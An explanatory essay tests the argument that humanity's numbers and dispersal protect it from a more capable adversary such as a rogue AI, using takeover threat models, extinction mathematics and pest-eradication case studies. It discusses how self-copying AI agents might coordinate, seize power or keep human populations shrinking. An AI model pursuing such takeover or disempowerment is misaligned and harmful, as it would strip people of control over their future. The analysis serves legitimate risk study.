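# Do greater numbers protect a weaker party against a more capable adversary?

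## What does the argument from numbers claim?

The argument from numbers is the claim that a large, dispersed population is safe from a more capable adversary because of its size and redundancy. Generals, pest controllers and network engineers all encounter versions of it. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people who use it argue roughly that a hostile machine would have to deal with every one of more than eight billion humans, who live almost everywhere on land.

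A compact statement comes from Michael Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article for Scientific American. Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, a research organisation best known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe. With an engineer and a mathematician he set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed across the planet". The team wanted a hypothesis that could fail, and one convincing scenario would have been enough to sink it. They also kept it narrow. The collapse of society did not count, only the death of the whole species, and they asked whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would ever try. (They came away thinking extinction very hard to bring about, though not impossible.)

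The opposite view is that humans would not have the advantage in numbers. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, a short answer on the educational site AISafety.info, makes this argument using "effective numbers", which are closer to how much each side can get done than to a headcount. An AI would probably process information far faster than people, and it could copy itself, perhaps millions of times. Its copies could inspect one another's thoughts, which would make it much easier for them to act together than for humans with diverse motives. Karnofsky (2022) similarly argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans".

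Karnofsky and AISafety.info accept that numbers matter a great deal, but deny that humans will have the greater numbers. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on extinction risks, raises a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that the number of people is irrelevant, because those who take over a country seldom do it by killing everyone who lives there.

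### The basic terms

A more capable adversary is an opponent that intends to win and that plans, adapts and acts better than any single member of the weaker side. Under this definition, it may or may not also outperform the members working together. For example, a grandmaster who can beat everyone in a chess club individually might still lose to the whole club conferring over one board.

The adversary in the AI case would be an AI agent, or many of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, and writers define it differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that surpasses human-level cognition. Karnofsky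 reserves the word for capabilities "vastly beyond those of humans". He thinks the danger does not depend on superintelligence, because systems of merely human ability could win if there were enough of them and they worked together. So an adversary can be more capable in the sense that matters here without meeting Karnofsky's definition of superintelligence.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not humans go extinct. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses the term in nearly the same sense, for AI systems actively seizing power and humanity losing its own as a result. He distinguishes this from a group of humans using AI to seize power over everyone else.

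Redundancy is having more members or components than are needed, so that the whole survives the loss of some. Common-cause failure is one event or weakness that destroys many members at once, so that their losses are not independent. A little arithmetic shows how the two interact. Suppose a hospital has ten backup generators, and each has a one in ten chance of failing on a given night. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. Now put all ten in the same basement, and suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that the basement floods. In general, with *n* generators, a chance *p* that each fails by itself and a chance *c* of the shared disaster, the chance of losing everything is

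*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

With these figures, that comes to almost exactly one in a hundred. Adding an eleventh generator in the same basement reduces *p*ⁿ, which was already negligible, but doesn't change *c*.

### Extinction and loss of control

Extinction is the death of every member of a population, and it can happen without anyone taking power over anyone else. For example, an asteroid could throw up so much dust that crops fail for years, until stored food runs out and the last people starve. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) includes this as one of its cases.

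Loss of control is a lasting state in which the weaker party survives but no longer decides its own future. The Existential Risk Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, a country of nine million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. That is roughly one death for every 7,800 inhabitants, not counting the soldiers who had died in the days before. The example is imperfect because armies from outside ended the occupation after five years. In a full loss of control, the weaker party would have no allies to free it.

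Published usage often separates loss of control from extinction less strictly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control scenario as one where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, with possible outcomes that range up to extinction. Karnofsky also covers both outcomes with one word, humanity's "defeat", which means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Bales is more careful and divides disempowerment into three kinds. Domination is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation takes away people's capacity to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation. This kind is closest to loss of control. Bales points out that it also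 raises the risk of extinction, because people who care whether humanity continues would no longer make many of the decisions they make now.

Having many people could prevent extinction without preventing loss of control. A few thousand survivors may be enough to avoid extinction, which is Vermeer's figure for a population that could eventually revive the species, so each additional person in an additional place improves the odds. But people keep control only if they go on making the decisions, and a million survivors hiding in forests would not be doing that.

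*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" to cover both AI systems that actively undermine control and humans who passively cede it, for instance by coming to rely on AI for most important decisions. The argument from numbers is about a contest with an opponent, so it is of little use against the passive kind, where people hand over decisions because it is convenient and there is no attacker to outnumber.

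### An adversary is not an accident

Most of what is known about humanity's ability to survive comes from hazards that involve no intent. A literature review, *Extinction of the human species*, finds that extinction from exogenous threats, those from outside humanity, is extremely unlikely, and the data there are comparatively good. The uncertainty is far greater for threats that humans create. The long record of surviving volcanoes and plagues is evidence about those hazards, and how far it applies to an opponent depends on what the opponent can do that they cannot.

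Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a useful way to see this. They treat extinction as something that has to get through three layers of defence: people prevent catastrophes, they respond to a catastrophe before it becomes global, and if it does become global some of them may still pull through. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it goes global once started, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe finishes everybody. A large, scattered population does much of its work in the last factor. With invented figures, if *c* and *g* are each one in ten and *e* is one in a thousand, the risk is one in 100,000. If an adversary can raise *e* to one in two, and changes nothing else, the risk becomes one in 200. Loss of control does not require anyone to get through that last layer.

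The same paper gives three direct ways for a catastrophe to reach everyone, any of which could make *e* that high. The catastrophe may be present everywhere people could live, like a lethal burst of radiation over the whole planet. People may carry it with them, as they carry a disease. Or somebody may be trying to reach everyone. The paper sets aside a fourth possibility, that a disaster hits every person by chance, as too unlikely to consider. Dispersal makes that unlikely, and this is the sound part of the argument from numbers where accidents are concerned.

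Accidental disasters don't target survivors. After an asteroid impact, for example, the winds determine where the dust settles, and stocking a shelter with ten years of food doesn't make a thick layer more likely to land there. A deliberate actor can work out where people would go and get there first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write of "anticipation of and response to possible survival plans".

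Accidents also do not adapt to defences. A river does not change its behaviour in response to a town's flood wall. Disease is a partial exception, since pathogens evolve resistance to drugs and immunity, but they do so through blind variation and selection, without planning how to get past any particular defence.

An adversary may also attack again because its first attack failed, whereas accidents such as earthquakes can recur, but not because the population survived the first one. A population with a 99% chance of surviving any one attack has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred, and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred, if the attacks are independent and no better than the first. Those chances would be lower if the adversary learned between attacks, though learning by the population would have the opposite effect.

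Ross Anderson and Roger Needham gave computer security a name for this difference when they wrote of "programming Satan's computer". In his 2001 foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, Schneier contrasts this with programming Murphy's computer, an ordinary machine that has to keep working despite random errors. Engineers have a good deal of research on handling such errors, but programming Satan's computer means assuming an intelligent and malicious opponent who makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again".

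Harm from AI can come from an accident or an adversary, and the adversary can be a person or a machine. Swoboda and colleagues describe two pathways from AI to extinction in the literature, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems with goals that clash with human interests. Like the second pathway, misuse involves an adversary, in this case a person aided by a machine.

### Six claims inside the argument

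People who say that humanity is too numerous to beat may mean any of six things, and they often mean several at once. Each of these claims can be true even if the others are false.

The simplest version of the argument is that there are too many people to kill. Vermeer notes that even a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive. Numbers protect people only if killing takes more resources as the number of victims grows, or gets harder as the survivors thin out, and the adversary runs out of means or time before it has killed everyone. The survivors must also be able to find one another, and to have and raise children fast enough to replace those who die.

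Another claim is that people are too dispersed for any single cause to reach them all. Some are at sea or otherwise out of contact for months, and some have several years' worth of stored food. This claim requires the groups' risks to be independent, so that whatever destroys one group does not also destroy the rest. Against an adversary, it also requires that no combination of causes, such as one for the cities and another for the islands, could destroy them all.

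A large population might also wear the adversary down through attrition, in which continuing losses or drains on resources exhaust an opponent that no single battle would defeat. Unlike the previous two claims, which were about survival, this one is about fighting back, so it bears on loss of control as well as extinction. It would be true if losses hurt the adversary, it could not replace them as fast as they occurred, and enough people were willing and able to keep inflicting them.

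Another claim is that no single loss would be fatal, because humanity has no one leader, capital or power station whose destruction would bring down everything else. This differs from dispersal, since a population can be spread over a continent and still depend on one electricity grid. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "leverage points" for places where a small cause has a huge effect, and expect to find them mostly in technological and social systems that people designed to concentrate power or control. The claim holds only if such points are few or have substitutes that do not share their weaknesses.

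A fifth thought is that the stronger side needs the weaker. People run the mines, power plants and chip factories, so an AI that killed them would cut off its own supplies. Vermeer's team listed the ability to operate without human support among the things an AI would need to wipe out humankind. This dependence protects only as many people as the adversary needs, and only for as long as it needs them. It also guards against loss of control only if people can withhold their work, because an adversary that depends on workers has as much reason to keep them working as to keep them alive.

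The last claim is that many people can out-think a single adversary. Eight billion people together know more than any one of them and will try more ideas, so a side might be cleverer overall even if each of its members is outmatched. This would require people to know different things, make different mistakes, and pool their knowledge quickly enough for the contest, in a way the adversary cannot block or corrupt. According to AISafety.info, human numbers help only if people cooperate and coordinate. The claim also assumes that the adversary is one agent or a few, but an AI that can copy itself could become many.

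## How much safety does a larger population add?

The claims that people are too many to kill and too dispersed to reach both assume that a population is in less danger as it grows. The formula for the hospital's backup generators also applies to people, with *N* as the number of people, *q* as each person's chance of dying independently of the others, and *c* as the chance of a single event that kills everyone.

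With *q* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.01, a population of one has a chance of about 0.109 of dying out. A second member lowers that to 0.020 and a third to 0.011, but with ten members it is still 0.010. After the third member, almost all the remaining danger comes from the shared cause. Halving *c* would lower the chance for three members to 0.006, which no number of extra members could do with *c* at 0.01.

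Engineers have studied shared causes closely, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading that work.

### Populations that can recover

Unlike generators, living things replace their losses. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, worked out how a population's average time to extinction, *T*, depends on its carrying capacity, *K*, the largest number its surroundings can support. In his model, the net growth rate (births minus deaths per head per year) stays constant until the population reaches *K*, where growth stops. The population counts as extinct when one individual remains. Lande then added three kinds of bad luck, one at a time.

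Some luck strikes individuals separately. One animal breaks a leg while another raises an unusually large litter, and in a big population such events tend to average out. If the average growth rate *m* is positive, *T* rises almost exponentially with *K*, in proportion to

exp(*aK*) / *K*, where *a* = 2*m* / *V*₁

Here exp(*aK*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *aK*. *V*₁ is the variance among individuals in how much each adds to the population in a year by surviving and breeding.

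Other shocks, such as a run of cold winters, affect everybody together. *T* then rises only as a power of *K*, in proportion to

*K*ᵇ, where *b* = 2*m* / *V*ₑ − 1

and *V*ₑ is the variance that the changing environment produces in the growth rate. If *b* is 1, doubling *K* roughly doubles *T*.

Shared shocks also reduce the long-run growth rate, *r* = *m* − *V*ₑ/2. A population that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 40% the next has an average growth rate of 5% a year but ends up 10% smaller. If the pattern continues, it will die out. So an adversary could push a population into decline by making its conditions erratic enough, even if average growth stayed positive.

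The table applies Lande's formulas to a population whose average growth rate is 5% a year, with *V*₁ set to 1 in the first row.

| Source of bad luck | Long-run growth per year | *T* if *K* is 100 | *T* if *K* is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual chance only | +5% | 45,000 years | 460 million years |
| Shared shocks, *V*ₑ = 0.05 | +2.5% | 3,800 years | 7,700 years |
| Shared shocks, *V*ₑ = 0.15 | −2.5% | 90 years | 112 years |

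Doubling the capacity multiplies survival time by about ten thousand in the first row, doubles it in the second and increases it by a quarter in the third.

Lande's third kind of bad luck is the catastrophe, which kills a fixed share δ of the population at random times. Its size on a logarithmic scale is ε = −ln(1 − δ). With λ catastrophes a year and a growth rate of *m* between them, long-run growth is *r* = *m* − λε. As long as *r* is positive, *T* again rises as a power of *K*, with exponent β/ε, where β is the positive solution of β / (exp(β) − 1) = λε / *m*. In Lande's example, each catastrophe leaves 13.5% of the population alive. If the survivors grow by 5% a year, *T* rises faster than in proportion to *K* when catastrophes come less often than about once every 130 years. When they come more often than once every 40 years, long-run growth is negative.

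The same arithmetic applies to Vermeer's disease, which kills 99.99% of people and leaves more than 800,000. If the survivors' numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would take about 920 years to return to its earlier size. Long-run growth would therefore be positive if such a disease struck every ten thousand years, but negative if it struck every five hundred. An adversary whose first attack fell short would be very unlikely to wait for the population to recover before attacking again.

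These results replaced a more pessimistic view. In 1987 Goodman concluded that under shared environmental shocks *T* always rises less than in proportion to *K*, so only enormous populations would be likely to last. In the same year Ewens and colleagues found that under catastrophes *T* rises only with the logarithm of population size. Shaffer combined the two findings and ranked catastrophes as the worst threat, followed by environmental shocks and then individual chance. Lande showed that both findings came from assuming negative long-run growth. He remarked that few species would exist today if Goodman's assumption were generally valid. He also found no general reason to rank catastrophes above environmental shocks, since either can be worse. His correction favours the argument from numbers, because it shows that a population of modest size can last a very long time through shocks and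 catastrophes if it grows back in between.

Marc Mangel and Charles Tier published a more flexible method in 1993. *The effect of density-dependent catastrophes on population persistence time* (Wilcox and Elderd, 2003) explains and extends it. For every possible population size, the modeller specifies the chances that the next short time step will bring a birth, a death or a catastrophe, and how many individuals a catastrophe might kill. The average survival time from that size is one step plus the average of the survival times from all the sizes the population could have after that step, weighted by their chances. This gives one equation per size, and a computer solves them together. Mangel and Tier's work, like Lande's, showed that catastrophes can make survival time rise either faster or slower as the population ceiling rises, and it helped persuade conservationists to aim for larger populations.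 According to the textbook chapter *Conservation of small populations*, they pointed out in a later paper that bad luck can wipe out a small population even when its average growth is positive.

Wilcox and Elderd used the method to study populations in which crowding makes catastrophes more likely. Disease and starvation are the two most common causes of mass die-offs in large mammals, and both probably get worse with crowding. In the model, populations of intermediate size lasted longest, and this remained true when they used data from a disease outbreak among Antarctic crabeater seals. In the simple formula for shared causes, crowding would make *c* rise with *N*. For example, if every member added 0.002 to *c*, with *q* still at 0.1, the safest group would have three members, and a group of ten would be almost three times as likely to lose everyone.

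Later theory has kept and refined Lande's main division. Yahalom, Steinmetz and Shnerb (2019), in *A comprehensive phase diagram for logistic populations in fluctuating environment*, considered shocks of limited size. If growth stays positive even in the worst conditions, survival time rises exponentially with capacity, despite the shared shocks. If growth is positive on average but sometimes turns negative, survival time rises as a power of capacity. If average growth is negative, survival time depends on the logarithm of the starting number, and spare capacity makes no difference. *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026) derives the same switch to logarithmic survival for a population in a single patch, at the point where random variation outweighs growth.

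Even a population with a long expected survival time can die out quickly once its final decline begins. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) describes extinction in a stable population as the result of a rare run of bad luck, and the fatal decline typically takes a time proportional only to the logarithm of *K*. A population that comes close to extinction in such a run but survives returns to its usual size.

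### Populations that keep shrinking

When long-run growth is negative, all three kinds of bad luck lead to roughly the same result in Lande's model. For a population that starts at *K*,

*T* = ln *K* / |*r*|

where ln *K* is the natural logarithm of *K* and |*r*| is the rate of decline without its minus sign. At a net loss of 5% a year, 8.2 billion people would last about 457 years. A population of 8.2 million would last about 318. The larger population has a thousand times as many members, and losing 99.9% of them shortens its life by less than a third.

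A population that declines by 5% a year halves about every 14 years. It takes 33 halvings to fall from 8.2 billion to one, and 23 to fall from 8.2 million to one. Another 8.2 billion people would double the human population but add only one halving, or about 14 years.

| Net loss per year | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million | 8,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,283 years | 1,592 years | 901 years |
| 5% | 457 years | 318 years | 180 years |
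| 20% | 114 years | 80 years | 45 years |
| 50% | 46 years | 32 years | 18 years |

The formula treats losses as continuous, so a rate of 50% a year leaves about 61% of the population after a year. Faster losses shorten the survival times in every column by the same proportion. A modest increase in the rate can also cancel a thousandfold advantage in numbers. A population of 8.2 billion declining at 7.2% a year dies out in about the same time as one of 8.2 million declining at 5%.

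All these times cover the whole decline, down to the last survivor. A population could lose control of its future in the first few years of that decline, or before it began.

The logarithm can also make greater numbers look less useful than they are, because it describes the average time to extinction. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025) warns against reading it as the chance of extinction within a fixed period, which can depend more strongly on the starting number. For example, if the long-run decline is 5% a year and the growth rate varies between years with a variance of 0.05, a population of 8.2 million has about a 45% chance of dying out within 300 years, compared with about 3% for one of 8.2 billion. Over 600 years, the chances rise to more than 99% and about 92%. Greater numbers therefore help a good deal if something will end the pressure in the meantime, but otherwise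 add very little protection.

### Does the rate of loss stay constant?

If a population loses a constant percentage each year, the number of deaths shrinks as the population does. At 5% a year, a population of 8.2 billion loses about 400 million people in the first year and only a few a year toward the end. A contagious disease might kill in roughly this way, because each new victim helps to spread it. An adversary with a fixed number of weapons might instead have a limit on how many people it can kill each year. Suppose that limit is 10 million, and that the population would otherwise grow by 1% a year. The adversary could kill 8.2 million people within a year, but a population of 8.2 billion would keep growing, because it would add 82 million people a year before those killings. Population size decides the outcome here because it determines whether the population grows or shrinks. The protection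 lasts only while the adversary's capacity stays small compared with the population.

Field records give some idea of how the rate changes as a population nears extinction. In *Quantifying the extinction vortex*, Fagan and Holmes (2006) collected records of ten wild vertebrate populations that researchers had counted every year, for at least 12 years, until they disappeared. For the nine populations of land animals (the tenth was a salmon run), the time left before extinction fitted the logarithm of population size much better than population size itself. On the fitted curve, each doubling in numbers corresponded to about six more years. A power law fitted about as well, so the relationship may not be logarithmic. Because Fagan and Holmes chose only populations that died out, their records can't show how much a larger population reduces the risk of a decline starting.

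Fagan and Holmes also found that the declines got steeper. The fitted loss was about 15% a year a decade before extinction and about 39% in the final year. The final drop explains some of that increase, but the losses still grew when they left it out. Williams, McRae and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the extinction vortex*, found the same acceleration in 35 vertebrate populations, most strongly in small-bodied species, though they took some of their records from the earlier study. Inbreeding is one likely reason, and another is that a few unlucky deaths matter more when few animals are left. If humans declined in the same way, the formula would overestimate the time they had.

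Hidden groups have the opposite effect. Suppose one person in a thousand lives somewhere remote, where the loss is 1% a year instead of 5%. After 457 years, when everyone else would be dead according to the formula, about 85,000 of the remote group would still be alive. In the long run, the population's growth rate approaches that of its best-protected group, and if that rate is even slightly positive, the population survives. An average rate of loss for all humanity can therefore be badly misleading, and an adversary would have to make every group that could sustain itself shrink, including any it had not found.

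A population may also adapt to a deadly change quickly enough to escape extinction, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, model it as a race between the population's decline and the spread of a gene that allows survival, either a new mutation or one that was already present but rare. If the gene spreads in time, the population falls and then rises again in a U shape.

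Population size can greatly affect whether a group adapts in time to survive. Suppose each individual has an independent chance *u* of carrying a trait that would save its descendants. In a population of *N*, the chance that at least one individual has it is 1 − (1 − *u*)ᴺ. If *u* is one in ten billion, that is about 56% for 8.2 billion individuals and less than a tenth of a percent for 8.2 million. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports that larger bacterial populations more often survived an otherwise lethal antibiotic. The researchers also varied genetic diversity without changing population size, and the more diverse populations recovered more often. Part of the protection that seems to come from numbers therefore comes from variety, and a billion near-identical members would have less of that protection.

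*Surviving environmental change* identifies cases in which a larger population is more likely to go extinct. Survival may depend on a gene that was already common before the environment changed. A gene that gives no advantage at first can become common by chance, and this happens more easily in a small population.

People can learn defences from one another within days, without waiting for genetic adaptation. A larger population has more people who might find a defence, and one person's discovery can protect millions, although the adversary could also learn from the survivors.

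### Whether an adversary can keep growth negative

Against a capable adversary, then, whether the population is growing or shrinking matters much more than whether it starts at eight billion. If people can replace their losses, even a much smaller population may last a very long time. If they can't, each doubling in numbers adds only one more halving to the decline. To cause extinction, the adversary has to keep growth below zero in every surviving group through all 33 halvings from eight billion people to one, whether by raising deaths, lowering births or striking again before people recover. At one halving a year, it would have to keep this up for 33 years while people tried to stop it.

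Other species have faced something close to this from humans. In *Anthropogenic, Ecological and Genetic Factors in Extinction and Conservation*, Lande (1998) names human activity as the main cause of sustained declines and extinctions, through land development, overexploitation, pollution and the movement of species to new places. People did much of this without intending to wipe out any species. Pest controllers do intend to wipe out their targets, many of which breed far faster than humans can.

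## When can a numerous pest be eradicated?

Eradication is the complete and permanent removal of a population from a defined area. Most pest controllers settle for less and keep numbers down year after year. In 1995 two Australian government scientists, Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, proposed six conditions for choosing between the two. They considered three of them necessary:

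1. Controllers remove animals faster than the population replaces them, at every density.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that could breed is at risk.

The other three conditions determine whether eradication is a better choice than continuing control. Controllers should be able to detect the animals when few are left, the benefits should justify the cost even after being discounted for the years they take to arrive, and neither legal barriers nor public opposition should stop the campaign before it finishes.

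The first condition means that the population must keep shrinking until no animals are left. Bomford and O'Brien also want a deadline, and count a campaign without one as continuing control. They quote the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who complained in 1977 that most attempts had become "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting", meaning that hunters were taking about as many animals each year as the survivors could replace.

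Byrom and Parkes summarise a later version in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*. This version keeps the three necessary conditions and adds a desirable one, that the campaign should do no net harm to other species or the environment.

### The last few animals

Killing part of a population leaves more food for the rest, which then breed faster and survive better. Bomford and O'Brien give estimates of how fast culled populations grow each year: 86% for feral pigs, 75% for feral goats, 23% for donkeys and 20% for horses. At those rates, hunters have to remove about 43% of the goats (1 − 1/1.75) and 46% of the pigs every year just to keep their numbers steady.

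The effort needed for each kill also rises as goats become scarcer. Suppose a hunter has a one in a hundred chance each day of finding and killing any particular goat. With 1,000 goats on the island, the hunter kills about ten a day. The last goat takes 100 days on average, even if the hunter is as good as ever and the goat is no more careful than the others were.

In practice, the last goats are more careful. It took 12 years to clear goats from Raoul Island, a remote New Zealand island of 2,943 hectares. The survivors of each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation grew back, which made hunting harder and gave the goats more to eat. Their birth rate doubled, so hunters had to remove twice as large a share of them to keep the population falling. The last five goats cost $10,000 each, and finding and removing the last one took 1,000 hunter-days.

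The goats' small numbers, their experience and the new cover made the campaign far more expensive, but the animals were still eradicated because someone was willing to keep paying and no more goats could reach the island.

Pest controllers have found ways around some of these difficulties. One is the "Judas goat", a goat with a radio collar that joins the remaining wild goats and leads hunters to them. This works because goats seek company, and it fails with feral pigs, which are less sociable. On Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, trapping possums stopped being effective once few were left, and trained dogs found the rest.

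On Kapiti, controllers met the third condition by using traps, poison and dogs together. This put every possum at risk, because an animal that was hard to catch in one way was exposed to another. If some possums avoid traps, trapping alone will eventually leave only those that do, especially if their young inherit the habit.

Controllers also have to decide when to stop. Byrom and Parkes point out that managers who can no longer find any pests must still put a probability on there being none. If *P* is the chance that the campaign has already succeeded, and *s* is the chance that a further search would find a survivor if there were one, then finding nothing raises the chance of success to

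*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *s*))

Suppose a team is 90% sure it has eradicated a pest. If it then does a search that would have a 53% chance of finding a survivor if any remain, and finds none, it can be 95% sure. To be 99% sure, it would need a search with a 91% chance. An adversary trying to kill every human would have the same difficulty, and if it stopped searching too early, it could leave a group that later recovered.

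A very small group may also die out on its own, but pest controllers can't count on this, because a single fertile pair can sometimes restart the population. Bomford and O'Brien quote Parkes's advice that an eradication operation that kills 99% of the animals has failed.

### Islands and continents

Eradication usually works on islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,550 reported attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from 998 islands up to 2019. More than half of the attempts were against rats, and the overall success rate was 88%.

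That rate represents 1,081 successes in 1,227 completed attempts. It leaves out 167 cases in which the pest later returned, and counting those as failures would lower it to about 78%. The true figure may be even lower, since people report failures less reliably than successes. Many of the islands were tiny, and half of the successful rat eradications covered about ten hectares or less. Success rates ranged from 73% for mice to 96% for stoats and their relatives, and the rate was 82% on islands where people live. Even so, hundreds of populations that had been breeding freely are gone. The operations have also become more ambitious, as the area treated each year kept growing after the number of attempts peaked in the mid-2000s.

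On continents, by contrast, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate by 1995, despite numerous attempts, according to Bomford and O'Brien. That still appears to hold if it means a whole continent, but regional campaigns have done better. In 2022 US agencies declared that they had eradicated the coypu, a large South American rodent, from the Maryland side of Chesapeake Bay after a campaign of about twenty years. Coypus remain in other parts of the United States, so Maryland has to watch for their return.

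Immigration explains much of why some eradication campaigns succeeded and others failed. Scotland eradicated its muskrats, an isolated population of fewer than 5,000, while campaigns against the same species failed in continental Europe, where it was widespread. The ecologist Michael Usher compared British campaigns and concluded that mobility mattered more than breeding speed. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but don't spread far. Its campaign against mink, which breed more slowly but travel much further, failed. This supports the claim that dispersal protects a pest, though here it did so by letting mink return to places that hunters had cleared.

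Without a barrier to reinvasion, controllers may have to eradicate the same pest again and again, indefinitely. By the mid-1980s California had completed 27 "successful" insect eradications, 15 of them of the same fruit fly. In an Australian nature reserve, clearing the resident foxes from 20,400 hectares cost about $18,000, excluding research, and keeping others out cost about $16,000 a year.

New Zealand is attempting eradication on a scale between that of a small island and a continent. Its Predator Free 2050 programme, which began in 2016, aims to rid the whole country of rats, possums, stoats and certain other introduced predators. After ten years it has cleared some local areas, but neither of the two main islands is free of any of these animals.

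The NZ Department of Conservation's *Mātauranga Māori and western science align for predator-free in Whakatāne* (2026) reports that a team of seven is removing the last trap-shy possums from 4,000 hectares in Whakatāne with AI-assisted traps. The project is one of 21 large ones with national funding. Possums are gone from the Otago Peninsula, and some of the funding announced in the New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) is for keeping them out. Auckland, the country's largest city, is only now getting its first urban mainland elimination project, announced in June in the New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026).

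Most predator control in New Zealand is still suppression rather than eradication. The Department of Conservation plans its largest predator control programme yet for 2026–27, covering a million hectares, or 12% of public conservation land. The New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) gives part of the reason. South Island beech forests dropped trillions of seeds this year, which feed a surge in rats and stoats. Last year's removal rate may therefore no longer be high enough.

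The government has also added feral cats to the list of targets, according to the Chinese magazine article *举全国之力杀猫，猫怎么成了新西兰公敌？* (杨, 2026). Pet cats are exempt, but people disagree about ownerless strays that live on food from humans. Bomford and O'Brien had doubted that anyone could eradicate feral cats where people keep cats as pets, because some pets will always escape.

### The emu campaign

People often cite a failed campaign against emus as a reason not to fear superintelligence. In November 1932, wheat farmers around Campion in Western Australia were losing crops to about 20,000 emus, so the government sent Major G. P. W. Meredith with two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The emus scattered into small groups when the shooting started. One gun jammed during an ambush, and when the soldiers mounted a gun on a truck, the ride was too rough for anyone to aim.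 The government called the soldiers back after about a week, sent them out again, and ended the operation in December.

Meredith reported firing 9,860 rounds and killing 986 birds. That is exactly ten rounds per bird, so the figures may not be exact counts. He also claimed that another 2,500 had died of their wounds. The confirmed kills came to about 5% of the emus in the district.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski told this story in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. In his version, the emus turned to guerrilla tactics and won. He also asked how Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Cegłowski was partly joking, but his serious point was that much greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that you can make another creature do what you want.

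That point is right, but the emu campaign is weak evidence about eradication because nobody attempted it. The farmers wanted to save their wheat. Three men with two guns worked for a few weeks in one district, while emus elsewhere in Australia were in no danger and could move in at any time. The campaign met none of the three necessary conditions.

A bounty scheme was more effective than Meredith's military campaign. It paid out on 57,034 emus in six months of 1934, about 58 times his confirmed total. Bounty hunters needed only rifles and a reason to keep going, not military organisation. Emus had already died out in the nineteenth century, without any army taking part, on King Island, on Kangaroo Island and in Tasmania, where they could not be replaced from elsewhere.

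The emus were scattered, mobile and quick to run, which made machine guns a poor way to kill them. But they survived mostly because Australians did not much want to get rid of them. An opponent that intends to win is by definition more committed than the Australian government was in 1932.

### Methods that work better as the target gets rarer

Machine guns work best against a dense flock, and each kill takes more effort as the flock thins out. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, worked out a method that becomes more effective as the pest population shrinks. Controllers breed huge numbers of an insect, sterilise them with radiation and release them. A wild female that mates only with a sterile male has no offspring.

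Suppose there are *N* wild females and equally many wild males, and controllers release *S* sterile males that compete on equal terms. The share of females that mate with a fertile male is then *N* / (*N* + *S*). If the population would otherwise multiply by *g* in each generation, the number of females in the next one is

*g* × *N* × *N* / (*N* + *S*)

In Knipling's example, *g* is 5, *S* is 9 million and *N* starts at 1 million. One female in ten mates with a fertile male, so 100,000 females breed, and fivefold growth brings the next generation to 500,000. Controllers then release another 9 million sterile males, which now outnumber the wild males 18 to one. The table compares this with a method that kills 90% of each generation before it breeds.

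| Generation | Wild females with sterile releases | Sterile males per wild male | Wild females with 90% killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 131,579 | 68 | 250,000 |
| 4 | about 9,480 | about 950 | 125,000 |
| 5 | about 50 | about 180,000 | 62,500 |
| 6 | none | – | 31,250 |

Both methods halve the population at first. Killing keeps halving it, as in the logarithmic decline described earlier, and takes 20 generations to bring it below one female. Releasing sterile males takes only five, because the same number of males has a greater effect as the population shrinks. Controllers also don't have to find the last insects, since the sterile males search for the remaining females.

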